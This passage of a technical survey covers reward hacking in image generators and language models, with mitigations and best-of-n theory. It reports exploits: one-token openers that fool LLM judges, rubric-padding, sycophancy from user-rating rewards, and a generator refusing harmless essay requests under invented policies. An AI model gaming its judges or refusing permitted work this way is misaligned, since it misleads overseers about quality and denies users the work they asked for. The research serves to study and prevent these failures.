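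The two methods could plausibly differ because of how they use the judge. According to *ReDiF*, backpropagation uses the judge's input gradient unaltered for each image, even where following it raises the score without improving the picture. Reinforcement learning never calculates that gradient. It compares the scores of randomly varied images, which smooths out small fluctuations in the judge's scores, and it limits the size of each update. Yet if both methods use the same random sampler, they follow the same gradient on average. Smoothing also can't remove a broad bias, such as HPS's bias towards vivid colour, because vivid colour still raises the score when the random variations are large.

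Differences in speed can also make the routes hard to compare. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that DRaFT raised scores faster than reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning levelled off after about 1,000 steps and DRaFT after about 4,000, but DRaFT took 8.4 hours and reinforcement learning took 12.1. If the methods are compared after a fixed time or number of steps, one may therefore be further into over-optimization than the other.

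Both routes can exploit the judge, since Hong, He and Liang all found exploitation with reinforcement learning. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) attributes this to the goal of maximizing the average score. If one image scores higher than all others, a generator gets the highest possible average by producing only that image. The paper defines reward hacking as this loss of variety and proves that it doesn't depend on flaws in the judge.

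The proof is sound for unlimited optimization, but it concerns a loss of variety rather than the fooling of a judge. Even a perfect judge of single images would drive the generator towards one excellent picture, which wouldn't be an adversarial example. Repeated styles are therefore weaker evidence of a faulty judge than warped tennis rackets are.

### Flattening the judge's score

If small changes to an image can raise its score sharply, they can probably lower it sharply too. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, use this to make backpropagation less vulnerable without retraining the judge. They replace the score r(x) with the lowest score among nearby images x′:

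r̃(x) = min r(x′), over all x′ within a distance ρ of x

Suppose a tiny change could lower one image's score from 10 to 4, while no tiny change could lower another's from 8 to below 7. Ordinary training favours the first image, but training on the flattened score favours the second.

Searching every nearby image would be impractical, so the program takes a single step against the judge's gradient:

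x′ = x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖

This penalizes steep slopes, as training a classifier on attacks does, but it changes only the generator, not the judge. Kim and Sim take a similar small step in the generator's weights to find images that score well even when the weights shift slightly.

They first tested whether sharpness goes along with exploitation. They defined sharpness as the average drop from r(x) to r̃(x) and tracked it while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS with DRaFT-K. PickScore and ImageReward stood in for human preference. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so images tended to score lower on both when HPS was sharper around them. Many things changed together during the training run, so the correlations don't prove that sharpness caused the decline.

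The researchers then added flattening to several existing methods, again with HPS as the training judge:

| Method | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT, flattened | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
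| DRTune, flattened | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.903 |

AlignProp is like DRaFT-K with a random K, and DRTune calculates gradients at only a tenth of the steps, spread over the whole process. AlignProp without flattening showed a mild sign of exploitation, because HPS rose while PickScore fell below the original model's. Flattening reversed that fall, but it also raised HPS by 7 points, so part of its benefit may come from more effective training rather than less exploitation.

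DRTune gained only 0.01 on PickScore. With just one of the two kinds of small step, its PickScore was slightly lower than without flattening (21.83 against 21.91). Most of the 17 people in a study preferred the flattened versions, but Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study was too small for firm conclusions. The method looks promising, particularly because it needs no new judge, but PickScore and HPS both build on CLIP and may reward the same faults.

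### Penalizing only the suspicious images

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, which discourages the generator from moving far from the original model. A study by He and colleagues found that the penalty protected image quality but slowed learning. In one experiment, they trained generators to draw the right number of objects. Accuracy was 28% before training. After 2,000 steps, it was 77% without the penalty and 41% with a fairly strong one.

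The GARDO method applies the penalty to only about 10% of images, those whose scores look least trustworthy. To find them, the program calculates the share of the batch that an image beats according to the training judge, then subtracts the average share it beats according to ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. An image that beats 95% of the batch on legible text, but only 30% and 40% according to the other two judges, gets 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 and is probably penalized. If all three judges rate an image highly, the difference is small and the image isn't penalized.

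GARDO also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator whenever the two have drifted too far apart, or after a set number of steps. This prevents an outdated reference from limiting the generator's improvement. To preserve variety, GARDO gives extra reward to above-average images that differ from the rest of their group.

A simpler change helped too. GRPO, the algorithm behind Flow-GRPO, calculates an image's advantage over its group as

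A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two images score 0.80 and 0.81, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore turn a meaningless difference into a strong training signal. He and colleagues left out this division for the two GRPO rows below. In separate runs, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps on legible text and for 2,000 steps on GenEval. Neither run used HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, in training.

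| Training | Text score | HPSv3 after text training | GenEval score | HPSv3 after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO matched the training scores of unpenalized GRPO with a much smaller drop in HPSv3, though on GenEval HPSv3 still ended below the original model's score. When text training continued to 1,400 steps, the text score rose to 0.96 and HPSv3 slipped to 9.51. ImageReward and the aesthetic score, which the paper also counts among its unseen measures, are less independent because GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalize.

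Liang and colleagues, however, found that a KL penalty mostly delayed exploitation. When runs with and without the penalty reached comparable scores, their images had similar faults. The ordinary KL runs in the table can't be used to test this, because they ended at lower training scores than the unpenalized runs. GARDO's results suggest that a more selective penalty can do more than delay exploitation, since GARDO reached the same scores as unpenalized training with less damage.

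### Training on several judges at once

Adding a second reward can improve qualities that the first doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues found that training on ImageReward alone made skin tones in generated portraits less varied. Their measure of imbalance, which is zero when images fall evenly into four skin-tone categories, rose from 0.567 to 0.659. Training jointly on ImageReward, skin-tone balance and the presence of requested objects reduced it to 0.499. Joint training gave an ImageReward score of 0.701, compared with 0.783 for training on ImageReward alone and 0.273 for the original model.

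Liang and colleagues use a critic, a modified copy of the diffusion model that takes an unfinished image and predicts the score of the finished one. Its predictions show which denoising steps helped, so the training doesn't have to credit every step equally. When there are several judges, the critic has a separate output for each, because their scores have different scales and respond to different features. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, separate outputs gave a GenEval score of 0.499, compared with 0.424 for one shared output.

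Training on several scores at once slows progress on each. After 300 rounds of training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the critic method reached 0.976 on GenEval when it trained on GenEval alone and 0.924 when it also trained on HPS and CLIP. Its HPS score was 0.364 when it trained on HPS alone and 0.313 when it trained on all three. GRPO's GenEval score dropped more, from 0.962 alone to 0.771 jointly. The effect was similar when He and colleagues gave legible text 80% of the weight and two other judges 10% each. The text score rose much more slowly than with GARDO.

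These numbers measure only the scores that the generators were trained to raise. The evidence that joint training reduces exploitation comes mainly from example images, in which adding HPS to GenEval brought back backgrounds and made scenes look more natural. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that joint training has limits, since training on HPS and Grounding DINO together still produced malformed objects, which neither judge reliably penalizes. Liang and colleagues likewise found that a second judge delayed exploitation but didn't end it. They recommend stopping training early, but deciding when to stop requires a measure of quality other than the training reward.

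## How do language models exploit reward models during training?

Engineers can train an image generator by passing the judge's gradient back into it. This doesn't work directly for text, so language models usually learn only from the scores of their judge, the reward model, but they still exploit it. The text typically gets better for a while and then worse, while the judge's score keeps rising. Many newer judges are large language models themselves, and the language models they train exploit them too.

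### Learning from scores alone

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to summaries of posts on the website Reddit, in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of summaries of the same post and pick the better one.
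2. A reward model learns to predict these choices. Its loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the choice people made.
3. The language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores.

The third step also includes a KL penalty. For a summary y of a post x, the full reward is

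r(x, y) − λ·log[p(y | x)/p₀(y | x)]

where p is the probability under the current model, p₀ the probability under the original one, and λ the strength of the penalty. If training has made a summary 1,000 times likelier, the logarithm is 6.9, and with λ = 0.05 the summary loses 0.35 points. The penalty keeps the model's output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model saw in its own training.

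A language model picks each token from a fixed list. A token can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, so the chain of derivatives from the score back to the model's weights breaks at that choice. PPO and similar algorithms therefore use the policy gradient, the same kind of update that DDPO applies to image generators. The update makes outputs more likely if they score above what the model usually gets on that prompt, and less likely if they score below it.

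Language models learn to exploit a reward model's errors because training reinforces outputs that score above average, whether or not they deserve to. Suppose one summary in 50 contains a phrase that the reward model overrates. Those summaries tend to score above average, so training makes the phrase more common, and the next batch contains more of it to reward. A model is much less likely to produce by chance a precise combination of thousands of tiny changes, like the ones that fool image classifiers. The exploits that language models learn therefore tend to be visible to readers, such as extra length or stock phrases.

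Lyu and colleagues turned this account into a prediction about which flaw a model will exploit first. A worthless string can spread only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates and called the product exposure. If a model writes "{" in 2% of its 256 responses per training step and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the string earns a reward about three times per step. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned an exploit, the first string to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The string that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six of those runs.

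In the same experiments, exploits appeared only on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared responses in groups of eight. If the judge accepts only one response in a group, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each gets only about 0.5. On a hard problem, a worthless string may be the only response accepted and so get the larger advantage. But the model must first produce the string by chance. Before the researchers planted such strings in the training data, they found only 19 in about 175,000 responses, so a serious flaw in the judge may go unexploited for a long time.

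### Summaries that only the reward model liked

Up to a point, RLHF worked very well on the Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model trained with RLHF, which had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how strongly each was optimized. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, people liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted otherwise, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

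An over-optimized model summarized a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with swearing and a plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend followed much the same template, with something "negatively effecting" something else and "pls halp" or "pls help" at the end. They still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

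Tests of the project's reward models suggest where some of this came from. When people improved a summary by shortening it, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time, so the model was biased towards longer summaries. A smaller reward model usually gave higher scores to summaries with "What should I do?" added at the end, even on a forum where people tell stories rather than ask for advice. These results only hint at a link to the template, since the over-optimized model had trained against an earlier version of the reward model. But people rejected the over-optimized model's summaries, so their high scores were the reward model's error.

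### Measuring the rise and fall

In their work on scaling laws, Gao and colleagues traced this decline using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each small reward model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and scored the generator's answers with the gold model.

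The gold score first rose and then fell, and two simple formulas described it well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gold score, shifted so that the original generator averages zero, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, α determines the early gains and β the later losses.

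For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, with a gold score of 0.8. Reaching it takes about 147 samples per prompt by the standard formula. At d = 4, the gold score is back to where it started.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β·log d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β·d. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, and the gold score there is about 0.9. These values are only illustrative, but in the experiments too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to reach its peak, and the peak was higher. The formula fails close to d = 0, where the slope becomes infinite.

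The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β fell smoothly as the size grew, so the researchers could predict the best result for a given size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

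The generator's size had little effect on how much it exploited the judge. The 6-billion-parameter generator gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same. These were the only two sizes tested, so the pattern may not hold for much larger generators.

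Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model's scores can't make the gold score fall.

Because this design treats the gold model's scores as the truth, it can't reveal outputs that fool the gold model. It also leaves out any mismatch between what people choose and what they want. In one example from the paper, the gold model scored a wrong answer above the correct one. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 samples and an answer about a pothole from 30,000. The gold model gave the sponge answer 0.48 and the pothole answer 0.55. The paper also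 warns that its curves may not hold for generators capable of deliberately manipulating the judge.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some methods train the language model directly on human comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. In theory, the best possible result of RLHF with a KL penalty is a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀(y | x)·e^(r(x, y)/λ). Solving this for the reward gives

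r(x, y) = λ·log[p(y | x)/p₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts this expression for r into the reward model's loss and adjusts p, the language model, to lower that loss. The language model's probabilities therefore act as an implicit reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 then compared the results with human-written summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Weakly constrained models often did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was the most stable of the three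 methods.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the results confirm the rise and fall but not which formula describes it.

Repeated exposure to the same comparisons can't explain a decline that begins during the first pass. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons don't determine how much probability the model should give to answers that aren't in them. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. If the original model gave A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is as low as possible whether the trained model gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and C 98%. In a small artificial example, all three methods did move probability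 to outputs outside the data.

Nothing scores the model's new outputs during DPO training, so this isn't quite a generator fooling a judge. But DPO and RLHF both rely on a limited set of comparisons, which leaves the quality of most possible outputs undetermined. In RLHF the generator searches for outputs that the reward model overrates, while in DPO probability can drift to bad outputs without any search. A rise and fall in quality therefore doesn't prove that a generator has searched out its judge's errors, and removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent the decline. The evidence depends on GPT-4, which may have its own biases about summaries.

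### When the judge is a language model

Engineers increasingly use a large language model as the judge, for instance to check an answer against a reference solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered a flaw when one of their training runs collapsed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The generator's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them even though its input included the correct answer.

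The researchers then tested several judges on ten empty responses of this kind, including a colon and a blank space, across five sets of questions. They also measured how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, on average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
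| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |

A judge's agreement with people did little to predict this flaw. Qwen2.5-72B was almost as good as GPT-4o on ordinary answers but accepted more than four times as many empty ones. Larger judges weren't reliably better either, since the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty responses than those with 32 and 72 billion. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. These cases are plainly the judge's errors, because nobody would count the word "Solution" as a correct answer.

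*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus noise, and treats exploitation as growth in the bias during training, so leniency alone doesn't count. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) adds that a constant bias only shifts the judge's curve up or down. Such a bias can't make a better judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise.

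In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this growth on medical and scientific questions, where the judge checked each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. They trained the same generator with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to count as met and calculated the share that three other language models all judged unmet. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

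Even after the generator was trained with the stronger judge, only language models that graded by the rubric preferred it to the original. Those that judged overall quality without a rubric preferred the original. The trained generator covered more of the rubric's points but was less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. The main fault was in the rubric, which measured coverage of those points rather than overall quality.

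### Fooling the gold model too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and smaller Qwen3 models as the judges used in training. Some of the Qwen3 judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's.

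Most generators trained with the non-reasoning judges reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell, a familiar pattern that using a larger judge only delayed. Generators trained with the reasoning judges kept improving on the gold score as well, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

A generator built on Llama-3.1-8B learned to exploit reasoning judges by refusing harmless requests, even though the judges had solved the problem by the standard of the original design. When a user asked for a 350-word essay about personal habits, the generator replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a marker indicating that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned this exact request. It used this strategy consistently across the roughly 100 outputs that the researchers inspected.

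The gold judge kept giving such outputs high scores even after the researchers added rules against the trick to its prompt. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. In the creative writing category, GPT-4.1 preferred the generator's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed this small model above Gemini 2.5. The generator was again exploiting an error, but one that the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 all shared.

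The reasoning judges may have picked up this weakness, along with the gold judge's standards, by imitating its reasoning, though the experiment didn't test this directly. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. One of these agreed with the gold judge about as well as the judge behind the refusal trick did (85.99 against 85.94 on a scale where 100 is perfect), but generators trained with it earned high scores from it and not from the gold judge.

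### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 failed in a different way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its routine evaluations looked good, and users who tried the model in a small test before release seemed to like it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

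The update seems to have increased users' approval in the moment. Users probably wouldn't have approved of text that had merely fooled a reward model, just as raters didn't approve of the over-optimized Reddit summaries. The main fault was therefore probably that the reward measured the wrong thing. But OpenAI's account doesn't show how each reward signal changed during training, so the model may also have exploited errors in a reward model. OpenAI's response fits the first explanation. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over testers' concerns even when user tests look good, rather than proposing to collect more ratings of the same kind.

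## Can picking the best of n samples fool the judge without gradients?

Picking the best of n samples can fool the judge, but only if the generator already produces outputs that the judge overrates. Keeping the highest-scoring output is a form of optimization even without gradients, and it gets stronger as n grows. At practical values of n, it usually improves the output. Whether increasing n eventually makes the output worse depends mostly on which outputs get the judge's very highest scores.

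### How far selection can move a generator

Rank everything a generator might produce by the judge's score, and give each output a quantile u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The best of n samples falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the selected outputs. For those outputs, log u averages −1/n, which gives the standard formula:

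KL = log n + (n−1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

The derivation assumes that the generator never produces the same output twice. Suppose it can only answer "yes" or "no", each half the time, and the judge prefers "yes". The best of 16 is then almost always "yes", but the divergence is only about log 2, or 0.69, and a larger n cannot raise it above that. Because of such repeats, the formula is only an upper bound. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 16 and δ equal to one in a million, that is less than 0.0005.

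A limit that matters more for fooling the judge is that best-of-n can return only what the generator has drawn, so it can't make any output more than n times as likely as before. Gradient search has no such limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used a gradient-guided search over tokens to find text that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The best text it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat, so best-of-n would need around 10^582 samples to have a good chance of drawing it. Best-of-n also couldn't realistically find the altered photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich", because an image generator would almost never produce those exact pixels.

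Repeated selection can overcome this limit. Nguyen and colleagues fooled image classifiers with an evolutionary search, in which small mutations could add up to an image that independent draws would practically never produce.

### When the judge's errors are normal

Suppose the judge's score is an output's quality plus an error, where the two are independent standard normal variables. The largest of 16 standard normal values is 1.77 on average. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring of 16 outputs has an average score of 1.77 × √2, or about 2.50. Quality and error have equal variance, so each contributes 1.25 to this average.

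*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

Quality keeps rising with n, but slowly, because the largest of n normal values grows roughly as √(2 log n). With n = 1,000, the selected sample has an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29. In this case, the main drawback of a large n is the extra computation.

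### When large errors are common

Suppose half of a generator's answers are right, with a quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a quality of 0. The judge again adds an independent error. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer with a certain score is right, which depends on the distribution of the errors:

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
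|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 86% | 73% | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

When the judge's errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that a right answer is far more likely than a wrong one to reach a score of 5. Student's t distribution produces extreme errors much more often. Under that distribution, a score of 100 requires an enormous error whether the answer is right or wrong, so such a score is little evidence of quality. The Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, falls in between.

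Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for bounded quality and independent errors in *Whether or Where?*. As n grows, the average quality of the selected sample approaches the maximum if the errors are normal and levels off below it if they are Laplace. If the errors are heavy-tailed, such as Student's t, average quality returns to the generator's original average.

An experiment can miss the decline in quality if it uses too few samples. In simulations with up to 512 samples, quality clearly rose and then fell when the errors had 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, which brings the errors much closer to a normal distribution, quality was still rising at 512 samples.

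### When bad outputs get the highest scores

Quality can also fall when all the scores are normally distributed. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze a judge that gives correct answers higher scores on average but gives wrong answers more varied ones. The highest of n scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so with enough samples the larger spread wins. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

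n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. If correct answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, n* is about 7. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.25 raises it to about 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide to where quality peaks, partly because it ignores how common correct answers are.

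Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with 10,000 answers for each. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The conditions for an eventual decline therefore seem common, though n* can be far larger than anyone would use.

Selection can even do worse than a random choice if the judge's errors are largest on the worst outputs. An ordinary accuracy test may miss this. The winner's average quality is

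∫ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du

where Q(u) is the average quality of outputs at quantile u of the judge's scores. With n = 64, nearly half of the weight falls on the top 1% of scores, which contribute little to a judge's overall accuracy. In one of the simulations by Gui and colleagues, quality declined even though the judge's ranking accuracy was 83%.

To see how often this happens in practice, they tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were at least as accurate as the average response. All six exceptions were on a set of Python programming problems. On those problems, the best of 32 according to Starling-7B was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a response picked at random. With Nemotron-340B, a much larger reward model, the gap was 7.6 points. The test can't show what would happen with thousands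 of samples.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty used in training can fail completely if the judge's errors have heavy tails. They write the judge's score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the original generator's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, another generator can have an arbitrarily high average score and, at the same time, an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The result applies to language models if the score depends only on the finished text. If quality itself is light-tailed, such a small divergence leaves average quality almost unchanged. They call this combination of high scores and almost unchanged quality "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's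 law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The proof works by moving a little probability to extremely high scores. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising the share of such outputs to 1% increases the average score by about 15 and the KL divergence by 0.15 nats. Raising the share of outputs above a million to one in 100,000 also increases the average by about 15, but increases the KL divergence by only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were light, with the probability of a score above x equal to e^(−x), both changes would increase the average by about 10 and the KL divergence by about 10 nats.

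The theorem shows that such generators exist, not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing during training. The problem can't occur if the score is bounded. Best-of-n also can't produce these generators at any practical n, since even the 1% example makes some outputs 10 million times as likely. But heavy-tailed errors can still undo the gains from best-of-n. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the original average as the threshold rises.

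*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. Order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average of p/q, whereas KL divergence is the average of log(p/q), so the Rényi version increases much more when a few outputs become vastly more likely. In the heavy-tailed example, it is 11.5 for the generator that favours scores above 1,000 and 18.4 for the one that favours scores above a million, so the more extreme strategy now receives a larger penalty.

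Real reward models may not have such tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 Llama responses with Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. On random tokens, a smaller reward model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. The text from the gradient-guided search scored only 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary responses. A generator that used this text 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points and add 13 nats of KL divergence.

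These tests cover only two models, so they can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere. But if the errors are light-tailed, the theorem doesn't explain the decline in quality that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in that experiment depended on quality. In one of their examples, the judge makes normally distributed errors on mediocre outputs and none on the others, so the highest scores go to mediocre outputs.

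### Selecting more cautiously

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask what we can guarantee if we know only that the judge's mean squared error on ordinary outputs, ε², is small. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score of 1, and the judge is right about all the others. Then ε² is just 0.0001. The chance of drawing a worthless answer is only 0.16% with 16 samples but rises to 63% with 10,000.

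Leaving out constants and logarithms, the paper proves that best-of-n falls short of a good comparison generator by at most

C/n + ε√n

where C is larger if the original generator rarely produces what the better one does. The first term shrinks as more samples make a good answer more likely to appear. The second grows because more samples also make an overrated answer more likely to appear, and the paper constructs cases where this loss really occurs. Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall is of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. For ε = 0.001, those are 0.01 and 0.001.

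Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism that achieves the better rate:

1. Draw n responses and get the judge's score r for each.
2. Give each response the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), where β sets the degree of caution and the program chooses λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Accept responses at random with probability proportional to their weights, and return the first one accepted.

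With scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and β = 0.2, λ is 0.33, and the chances of selection are about 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. The method limits how much any response's chance of selection can grow, however many samples it uses. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no weight can exceed 11. The overrated answer that made up one response in 10,000 would be selected at most about 0.1% of the time, even with a million samples.

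The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with answers from the language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single random answer:

| Judge | Parameters | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
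| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

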